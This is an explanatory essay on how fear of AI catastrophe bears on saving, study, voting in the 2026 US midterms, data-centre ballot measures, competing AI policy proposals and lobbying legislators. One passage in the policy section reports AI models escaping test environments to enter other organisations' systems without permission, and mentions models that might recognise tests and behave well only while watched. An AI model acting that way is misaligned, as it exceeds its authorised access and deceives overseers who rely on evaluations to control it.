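Beliefs about AI catastrophe can reasonably change some plans that do nothing to prevent one, such as saving for retirement. If humanity went extinct, someone who had stocked a pantry would have lost only the price of the food, but someone who had saved for decades would have given up far more than someone who had spent the money. The chance of extinction therefore matters more when deciding whether to save for retirement than when deciding whether to stock a pantry.

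The risk of an AI catastrophe has little effect on the expected return from saving unless the chance is high. Suppose a catastrophe would make a person's savings worthless. A 5% chance of that over 24 years, the higher of the Forecasting Research Institute panel's two estimates for 2050, lowers the expected return by about 0.2 percentage points a year, roughly the effect of a slightly higher fund fee. For a person who puts the chance at 50%, the expected return falls by almost 3 points a year, which could cancel much of what an investment earns after inflation.

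People who expect AI to go well may also see less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, argue that the prospect of either extinction or very rapid growth should make people save less, because their savings would be lost in the first case and less needed in the second. But AI could also lower wages while raising the value of shares and property, which would leave people with savings much better off than those without. Even fairly pessimistic people have a reason to keep saving something, because a person who saves too little and lives to 90 may be poor for decades, while one who saves too much before a catastrophe has missed some holidays and meals.

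Some people have already changed their plans. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he does not put money into a retirement account because he does not expect the world to be around. He works on AI risk, so he is not an ordinary citizen, and a few cases like his do not show how common such choices are.

Research on an older fear, nuclear war, covers more people. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), the economist Joel Slemrod compared wealthy countries. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about 4 points lower. Countries differ in many other ways, so fear may not have caused the whole gap.

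Students face a similar choice because the benefits of a long course of study come late. Forbes reported in 2025 that one student had left MIT partly because she worried that AI might kill her before she graduated. A person who expects only a few more years of normal life has a reason to prefer a short course, or to study something for its own sake. But someone who gives up medical school loses a medical career if no catastrophe comes. For many students, the chance that AI changes the job they are training for will matter more than the chance that it kills them.

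Deciding whether to have children raises moral questions. Some people think it is wrong to bring a child into serious danger. Others reply that a short life can still be good, and that people have had children through wars and plagues. By the panel's estimates, a child born today is much more likely than not to avoid an AI catastrophe.

Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 39% said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. Some of them may have children anyway, since hesitation at 20 is a weak predictor of what a person does at 35. People can also wait to learn more about AI before deciding whether to have children, but they may lose the chance if they wait too long. Delaying saving or studying has drawbacks too, but a person can return to either later.

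## Voting on candidates and local ballot measures

Unlike storing food or putting off having children, voting might make an AI catastrophe less likely, because governments can set rules for the companies that build AI. In most elections, voters choose between candidates who also have positions on taxes, health care and dozens of other subjects. Some voters also decide a single question directly, such as whether a company may build a data centre, a warehouse of computers where companies train and run AI systems.

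A vote for a candidate affects the risk only if it helps decide the race and the winner acts differently on AI than the loser would have. Enough other legislators then have to support a law, a president or governor has to sign it, and the law has to change what developers do. A bill can lose force late in this process. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and penalties in New York's RAISE Act, which regulates large AI developers, before it became law.

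### The chance of a decisive vote

*Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) argues that voting in a large election can be rational for someone who cares about other people, even though one vote almost never changes the result. *Why vote?* (Gelman, 2005) uses a simpler form of the civic-action formula, U = p × B − C, where p is the chance that the vote is decisive and B is the whole benefit if the better candidate wins.

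The chance p that one vote decides an election is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, n. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate will get between 48% and 52% of the vote and considers every total in that range equally likely. With 10,000 voters, the range contains 400 possible totals, so the chance of a tie that one more vote would break is about 1 in 400. With 100 million voters, it is about 1 in 4 million.

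The public benefit grows with the population, which cancels the fall in p. Suppose the better candidate would make each resident $100 better off, and there are two residents for every voter. In the town, a decisive vote is worth $2 million to the public, so a 1 in 400 chance of casting it is worth $5,000. In the country, a decisive vote is worth $20 billion, so a 1 in 4 million chance of casting it is also worth $5,000. The voter's own expected gain drops from 25 cents in the town to a four-hundredth of a cent in the country, so a selfish person has no reason to vote in either. Someone who cared about each stranger a hundredth as much as themselves would value the vote at about $50 in both.

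Edlin and his co-authors add that turnout partly regulates itself. If many people stay home, each remaining vote is more likely to decide the result, which gives some of those people a reason to vote.

A US presidential election is more complicated because candidates win it state by state. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) used forecasts from a week before the 2008 election to estimate a voter's chance of deciding it. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the state would be necessary for victory by the chance of a tie there if it was. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado, the four closest states, had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency, far higher than a voter in a safe state. The national average was 1 in 60 million.

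In a simpler election, where the candidate with the most votes wins, the philosopher Toby Ord has shown that the chance of one vote being decisive can't be much lower than 1/n, where n is the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. Gelman's *A new argument for estimating the probability* discusses the proof, which assumes that the forecast has a single peak, so that results become less likely the further they are from the most probable one. The chance of a decisive vote is then at least twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by n. In a congressional district with 300,000 voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance of winning, the chance is at least 1 in 1.5 million.

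### Objections to the argument

The philosopher Jason Brennan disputes p and B in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020). EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Brennan points out that researchers disagree about how to calculate p, and that most models make it very low. For example, a model that treats every voter as tossing a slightly biased coin makes a tie in a large election almost impossible. Real forecasts are much less certain because polls can be wrong by several points, so Brennan's objection to p is not very strong for close races.

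The objection to B is harder to answer. Brennan objects that people who would demand careful measurements before giving to a charity guess how much better one candidate is than the other. If they guess wrong about which candidate is better, a decisive vote does harm. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, a reply to Brennan, argues that voting is rational if p is at least one divided by the number of citizens and the better candidate's average benefit per citizen is at least twice the cost of voting. But a voter still has to identify the better candidate. The philosopher Chris Freiman, whom Econlib quotes, thinks this is the real burden of voting. He compares voting to the SAT, an American college entrance exam that takes a few hours to sit and years to prepare for.

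Both sides can agree that an ill-informed vote is worth less than the formula suggests. For AI catastrophe, voters would need to know how each candidate would change the risk, and the 2008 estimates don't include that information.

### One per cent or 56 per cent

Americans elected a new Congress on November 3, 2026, and AI was a bigger subject than in any earlier campaign. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), a survey of 3,000 voters, reports that Democrats won their largest majority in half a century. Democrats whose platforms included hard-line positions on data centres also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

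Pollsters gave very different answers about whether AI moved votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was the bottom option, "at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In the NBC News exit poll, by contrast, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, compares that result with the AP Voter Poll and an OpenAI-funded national survey by TrueDot. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes an NBC poll from before the election.

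| Poll | What respondents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | Said what drove their vote | 1% AI |
| NBC, before the election | Named the most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| TrueDot | Named the most important issue in their vote | 3% data centres, 14th of 15 issues |
| AP Voter Poll | Rated AI data centres as a factor | About 25% "crucial" |
| NBC exit poll | Rated AI and data centres as a factor | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

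The low figures come from questions that made voters choose between issues. A voter who worried a great deal about AI but slightly more about grocery prices would not be counted as choosing AI. The exit poll let voters rate every issue highly, and 90% gave a high rating to corruption, 89% to the cost of living, 74% to the war with Iran and 73% to immigration enforcement. On average, voters must have rated nearly four of the five issues (these four and AI) as crucial or major. The polls also covered different subjects. Some pollsters asked about AI, others about data centres, and NBC's exit poll asked about both together.

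TrueDot randomly split its sample to test the effect of wording. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. People are apparently reluctant to say that something had no influence unless a pollster offers them that answer.

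An issue's salience is how high it ranks among the things people think about, for instance when they vote. Politicians care about salience because they can't lose a seat over an opinion that never changes a vote. Xu and colleagues let voters choose five issues, and 60% chose the cost of living, followed by jobs and the economy at 39%. AI was not among the leading issues the researchers reported. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their community but still voted for Republicans.

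Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, nevertheless thinks they mattered. Many voters expected them to raise electricity prices, so some of the anger about data centres may have shown up as anger about the cost of living. Reason also mentions that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, which is evidence against its view. Perhaps that was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the candidates differed less on the issue.

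None of these questions separated catastrophe from people's other objections to AI. If only 1% of voters put AI first, even fewer must put the risk of extinction first. Candidates therefore had little to fear from those voters, although even a small group can matter in a close race.

### What the AI industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the election through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million figure in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) is much larger because it includes cryptocurrency companies, which spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone.

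Most of the AI money came through two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, although CNBC reports that Anthropic's $20 million was only for educating the public about AI policy.

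The networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a rejection of regulation.

Leading the Future's biggest expenditure on a competitive race in the November election was $4.8 million, by Stan's count, which its affiliates spent supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races also lost, but it was a bad year for Republicans generally, and they might have lost by more without the money.

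The networks' successes are also hard to interpret. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, but super PACs can get a high success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises.

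Some advocates of strict AI rules won. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, wants a federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored a broad state AI law, unseated a Republican congressman with help from Public First. Their victories came during a Democratic landslide, so they are weak evidence that voters wanted those policies. The winners could still affect what Congress does about AI, even if voters elected them for other reasons.

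The change of party control could also matter. Republicans in Congress had tried several times to override state AI laws, and in July their House leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC that doing so would be the foundation of any AI bill. They have since lost their majority and will need Democratic votes. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu said members of both parties opposed overriding state laws without a replacement. A new federal law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

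### The data-centre measures

Voters in ten states also decided local questions about data centres on November 3. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections, counted 41 measures, and that voters favoured limiting development in 40 of them. Lundry's tracker covers 47 measures, and voters favoured limits in all but one. The exception in both counts is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects.

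Voters approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses, among other limits. They also rejected four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already failed. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory.

An individual voter had far more influence on a local ballot measure than in a national election. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, 627 people voted on whether to adopt zoning, the township's only way to get a say over a proposed data centre. The measure passed with 53%, so about 20 people could have reversed the result by switching sides. The decision had visible consequences that could well affect people living nearby.

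Most voters do not seem to have treated data centre measures as decisions about AI catastrophe. When TrueDot asked people nationally what worried them about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, also lists noise and the amount of land used among voters' worries, and jobs, investment and tax revenue among the benefits. Some people in Buchanan's focus groups doubted that data centres would create many jobs and described them as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

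People also objected more to data centres closer to home. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centres nationally, 52% opposed them in New Jersey, and 65% opposed them in their own town. Someone worried only about extinction would have no reason to object more to a nearby data centre than to a distant one. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a survey of 1,000 Americans for Harvard's Salata Institute, found that people judge data centres much as they judge other big industrial projects nearby.

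Some voters, though, may have seen the data centre as a symbol of AI in general. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said in Newsweek's webinar that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres. The 15% who named AI harms may have included people who feared for their jobs as well as people who feared catastrophe.

A ban on data centres could affect the risk of catastrophe even if nobody voted for it for that reason. Training the most capable AI systems takes enormous computing power, so a shortage of sites might slow companies down and give researchers and governments more time to prepare. The votes could also frighten politicians. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, noticed that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

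But a developer that can't build in one town can try another. Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, already has more than 200 operating data centres, and a ban on new ones would leave those running. Many data centres have nothing to do with training advanced AI. If enough towns refused, companies might move to countries with weaker oversight, and a delay that affected only the more careful developers could make catastrophe more likely. Politicians might also satisfy voters by opposing data centres without doing anything about the AI systems that run in them.

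A local ban probably has very little effect on the risk, and it is hard to be confident whether it raises or lowers it. Residents therefore have better reasons to decide based on bills, water, noise and tax revenue, which they can investigate.

### What a voter would need to know about candidates

A voter who wants to take AI catastrophe into account has to know what each candidate would do about it, which is hard to infer from the candidate's general feeling about AI. The voter can ask whether the candidate would require tests before a company releases a powerful system, make companies report dangerous incidents, or override state laws. Opponents of regulation need the same answers because they may want to vote for a candidate who would block such rules. It also helps to know whether the candidate is likely to sit on a committee that deals with AI.

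In 2026, the two big networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). A viewer could easily watch one without learning that an AI group had paid for it because of the candidate's views on AI.

Newsweek scored every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. The scorecard covered safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security and data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the two parties' averages were close on everything except data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A voter could therefore learn little about a candidate's position on safety from the candidate's party.

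The safety score is more useful than the overall score, which could make a member look sceptical for opposing a data centre. But the scorecard rated only sitting members, so voters could not use it to compare an incumbent with a challenger. Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. Many of them were defending competitive seats in a bad year for their party, so their losses don't show that voters punished them for being boosters.

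Other guides track AI groups' political spending. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* describes a website that lists this spending and endorses nobody. Common Dreams reported that the progressive group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, which shows whom the biggest AI super PAC supports and opposes. Such guides are a useful starting point, but they can mislead. A New Yorker who saw that Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores might have assumed that Lasher opposed AI safety rules, although he had campaigned for AI safety. CNBC found that the networks agree on some safeguards, and Leading the Future supported the final version of the RAISE Act.

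Voters who would choose the same candidate whatever they learned about AI can skip this research. Voters in a district where one party always wins by 40 points can skip it too, unless that party's primary offers a real choice between candidates.

### Voters in other countries

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. China does not hold competitive national elections, so its citizens can't vote out a government over its AI policy. People in most other countries can vote, but their governments cannot order an American company to stop training a system.

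Some of those governments still have influence. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its roughly 450 million residents, and its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Netherlands controls exports of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Smaller countries can support international agreements or prepare for an engineered pandemic, and those preparations would help their own residents wherever the pathogen came from.

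If a country's government has less influence over AI risk, having fewer voters partly makes up for it. By the 1/n rule, a voter in a country with a fiftieth as many voters is about 50 times as likely to be decisive. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere has the same benefit whichever country does it. So if the parties disagreed about AI to the same extent, the vote would be worth as much even if the government had only a fiftieth as much effect on the risk. In many countries, though, the parties have barely taken positions on catastrophic risk, so voters have little reason yet to choose between them on that basis.

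## Deciding which AI policy to support

Before comparing candidates on AI or writing to a legislator, a person has to decide what they want the government to do. They can favour one or more policies, oppose them all or stay undecided. Their preference affects the risk only if they act on it, but it can guide many votes, letters and donations, so a mistake in choosing it carries over into all of them.

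### The main options in late 2026

In the United States, the alternative to a new federal law is mostly voluntary promises by AI companies. On September 29, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

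Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of this light approach as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Supporters argue that engineers understand their own systems better than officials do and can change a test in days, while Congress may take years to change a law. Trump also fears that a slowdown would give China an advantage. People who find catastrophe implausible think a strict safety law has costs and prevents almost nothing. The main objection is that a company can break a promise without penalty just when keeping it would hurt its business, for instance because a competitor is about to overtake it.

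Other people want to make such checks compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development of the most advanced AI. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law could stop a dangerous system while leaving companies free to develop safer ones.

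David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic could afford inspections that would ruin a smaller competitor, so its support for them is only weak evidence that they are in the public interest, though it is not evidence that they would fail. Major developers had backed Amodei's general call for a slowdown in September, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, but the detailed proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

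Tests may also miss the danger, because a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Recent accidents give some support to both sides. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. The tests exposed behaviour the companies needed to know about, but they also gave the models an opportunity to enter real systems.

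A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. One argument for the ban is that if nobody knows how to control a system smarter than people, the safest course is not to build one. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

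Opponents reply that China would keep developing AI. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. The ban would also be hard to define. The bill covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and AI already surpasses people in many fields, so regulators would have to decide how many fields are enough for the ban to apply. The bill had little chance of passing in the outgoing Congress. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, and Trump could still veto it.

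An international agreement is meant to answer the objection about China. Sanders compares it to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Under that 1987 treaty, which covered intermediate-range missiles, each side sent inspectors to the other's bases to confirm that the missiles were gone. AI would be harder to inspect, because a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or serving videos. Supporters of a treaty can point out that only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors might track those instead. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, while keeping American export controls on chips. He welcomed White House steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents to Beijing.

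Some people prefer policies that keep the most careful developers in the lead. A citizen who agrees might support export controls, or rules requiring the government to buy AI only from companies with good safety records. Amodei argues that a careful company can lead others to adopt safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. It is also hard to decide which company is most careful, since every company has a reason to claim that it is.

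These options overlap. A person could want compulsory tests now and a treaty later, or accept a pause only if China joins it. Amodei and the accord both call for outside checks, so choosing between them largely means deciding whether the law should punish a company that skips those checks.

### The beliefs behind the disagreement

Supporters of different policies often disagree about a few factual questions. The answer to each question could change which policy a person should support.

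| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is catastrophe plausible? | Some costly precautions may be worthwhile | Judge each policy by its other effects |
| Would rivals stop too? | A pause or ban lowers the risk | A pause may hand the lead to someone less careful |
| Could inspectors catch a country that cheats? | A treaty could last | A treaty restrains only the honest |
| Do tests detect danger in time? | Compulsory testing may make a ban unnecessary | Testing gives false reassurance |
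| Would companies keep costly promises? | Voluntary arrangements may be enough | Promises need legal penalties |
| Would delay cost many lives or much income? | A long pause needs a large reduction in risk | A pause is cheap insurance |
| Do other companies copy a careful leader? | Keeping that company ahead helps | Its lead mainly speeds up the race |

People can decide whether to support a policy without resolving every uncertainty about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States is considering a one-year pause. If rivals pause too, the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 300 million people falls by one percentage point, which saves 3 million lives on average. If rivals carry on, the chance rises by half a point, which adds 1.5 million deaths on average. If nothing else is considered, the pause is worthwhile when the chance that rivals pause too is more than one in three.

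If the pause also delays medicines that would have saved a million people, the chance that rivals stop has to be above 56% for the pause to be worth supporting. A person who puts that chance at 50% would oppose the pause, but good evidence that China was willing to stop could change their mind. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, the threshold is only about 34%, so the delay hardly affects the decision.

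A sceptic might think a pause would reduce the risk by only a hundredth as much. Even if every rival stopped and the catastrophe would have killed everyone, the pause would save 800,000 lives on average but lose a million. The sceptic should therefore oppose it whatever China does, at least if they count only people now alive. An article about Chinese intentions would help the person at 50% decide, but not the sceptic, who would learn more from evidence about how dangerous AI is or how much the pause would delay medicine.

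### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say they want more caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. In it, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) asked about specific measures. According to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything.

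The descriptions in this table follow the published reports closely, with the exact words in quotation marks:

| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Quinnipiac | Importance of establishing "guardrails for AI systems" | 91% very or somewhat important |
| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
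| Quinnipiac | "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", one of four options | 30% |
| Quinnipiac | Slowing development down, another of the four options | 47% |
| Bryson Gillette | "companies building superintelligent AI" | 58% oppose |

A campaigner for a ban could cite the 58% and an opponent could cite the 30%, but differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence, which many people find frightening, and respondents could oppose it without supporting a halt to other AI work. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" AI and offered slowing down as an alternative to stopping, which somebody who dislikes the idea of superintelligence could easily choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

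The 30% may not all want a ban like the one in the Sanders bill. Quinnipiac's option would halt development only until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, so people who support compulsory testing might also choose it. None of these questions covered prison sentences or what should happen if China kept developing AI.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% of respondents supported guardrails in general, and nearly as many, 86%, supported safety standards that might slow development. Most of them probably didn't see a slowdown as a drawback, since 77% chose either to slow down or to stop when asked about pace. A harder test of their support would mention something they want to keep, such as earlier cancer treatments or an American lead over China.

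AP-NORC asked separately about competition with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. Respondents could rate both goals highly, so the figures don't show which goal they would put first if a policy helped one and hurt the other.

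These comparisons show only roughly how wording affects answers, because the polls also differed in whom they asked and when. A pollster could measure the effect properly with a split sample like TrueDot's, mentioning China to only half the respondents.

### Do beliefs about causes change policy support?

Two people can be equally afraid of AI and want different policies because they expect the danger to come from different sources. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Someone in the larger group has a reason to want strict safeguards on existing models, since a terrorist doesn't need superintelligence to cause harm with AI. Someone in the smaller group might care more about limits on AI that designs its own successor. A person who fears a seizure of power may distrust any rule that leaves advanced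 AI to the government and a few approved companies.

Research on climate change suggests that people do connect causes with policies in this way. *Laypeople's Affective Images of Energy Transition Pathways* (Böhm, Doran and Pfister, 2018) summarises an earlier study in which people who blamed carbon dioxide favoured measures aimed at carbon, such as taxes on fossil fuels. People with vaguer ideas about the cause favoured general green policies, such as funding research. Those who mainly blamed natural events, such as volcanic eruptions, were the strongest supporters of engineering technologies.

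A closer parallel to AI catastrophe is the sixth mass extinction, the current rapid loss of species, which many scientists blame on human activity. For *Mental models of the sixth mass extinction* (2026), Shreedhar surveyed 739 British adults in July 2022. Only 28% had heard of the extinction, but 93% agreed that it was happening after reading a scientific explanation. In a regression that held other measured factors constant, the more strongly people believed that direct human causes such as changes in land use were responsible, the more they tended to support conservation policies such as protecting habitats (standardised coefficient β = 0.44).

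A coefficient of 0.44 means that if one person scored one standard deviation higher than another on the belief, and the same on everything else in the model, the regression would predict 0.44 standard deviations more support for conservation. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The association is fairly strong for an attitude survey, and chance is unlikely to explain it, since the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.36 to 0.53.

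The association does not show that teaching people about causes would raise their support for policies. People who already like conservation may be more inclined to blame humans for extinctions, just as someone who dislikes large companies may be more inclined to believe that AI companies are endangering everyone. Something Shreedhar didn't measure could also influence both beliefs. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which would make their answers correlate even if neither belief influenced the other.

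The causes people named were less useful for predicting what they would do themselves. The main predictor of their willingness to change their own behaviour was whether they thought the change would be effective. Believing that one kind of action worked sometimes went with less support for others. People who thought conservation policies were effective tended to support other types of policy less, after controlling for their other answers. If the same happened with AI, a message praising company safety tests might reduce support for a treaty, even among people who could reasonably want both.

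*Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation* (Sewell, Rayner and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on whether understanding causes changes people's choices. Participants ran a simulated economy and were asked to at least double its size by setting a growth target each year. High targets worked at first, but they also produced emissions, and the resulting warming later damaged growth. By the time the damage was obvious, it could be too late to reverse. The researchers explained to only some participants how the economy, emissions and warming were linked. Those participants chose more cautious targets, came close to the best possible strategy and avoided dangerous warming. The benefit lasted for more than 200 decisions.

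The experiment provides better evidence than a survey would that an explanation can improve decisions, but it didn't measure support for real policies. The researchers also knew the correct causal model because they had written the equations. For AI, an explanation that treated loss of control as certain, or as impossible, might change people's policy choices just as much without improving them.

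### Choosing whom to trust instead

Some people think it is unrealistic to expect a bus driver to judge whether a test can detect a deceptive AI. Even specialists disagree about this, and reading a few articles could leave the bus driver more confident but no more accurate. On this view, citizens should pick a person or organisation they trust and support the policy it recommends, just as they find a good doctor when they are ill instead of studying medicine.

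But choosing an adviser is also difficult. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use: how well the experts argue against each other, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

Each of these is harder to use for AI than for medicine. Agreement among many experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views independently, and many people who work on AI safety have read the same authors. Distinguished computer scientists hold opposite views, so credentials don't show which side is right. Amodei knows a great deal about AI but runs a company that the rules would affect. Employees who endorse a ban that could end their own projects seem to be arguing against their interests, but people who already feared AI may have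 been more likely to join safety teams. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, but people do have records on smaller questions, such as when a model would be able to do a particular job, and a novice can check those.

The public also trusts few advisers. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Someone who trusts neither party can still look for advisers who usually disagree and see where they agree about AI. Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, but two politicians can both be alarmed about AI without knowing which law would reduce the danger.

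Citizens can also rely on experts for some questions and judge others themselves. They may need an expert's opinion on whether a test detects deception, but they can see for themselves that a voluntary accord has no penalties, or that a national ban doesn't bind other countries. Participants in Sewell and colleagues' experiment made better choices once somebody had explained how the parts of the climate system were connected.

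Advisers cannot fully settle which policy a person should support, because the choice depends partly on values. A doctor can say that an operation has a 2% chance of killing the patient and a 60% chance of ending the pain, but the patient has to decide whether the pain is bad enough to take the risk. An AI expert might estimate that pausing AI development for a year would lower the risk of catastrophe by a certain amount and delay new medicines by a year. Two people who believed both estimates could still disagree about the pause, for example because one has a child waiting for a treatment.

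## Contacting legislators, signing petitions and protesting

A citizen who has decided which AI policy to support can write to a legislator, sign a petition or join a protest without waiting for an election. Each action affects the risk only if an official learns something from it and acts differently as a result.

*Exploiting Information Power*, a Princeton textbook chapter on lobbying, explains what an official could learn from a message. A senator may not know whether a bus driver cares enough about AI to base a vote on it, and can learn this from the driver's message, even though the driver can rarely tell the senator anything new about AI itself.

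### From the citizen to the vote

In the US Congress, a junior staff member or intern usually reads a message from the public. They check that the sender lives in the district, record the subject and whether the sender supports or opposes a bill, and send a standard reply. Most legislators see only a tally, perhaps with one or two memorable letters.

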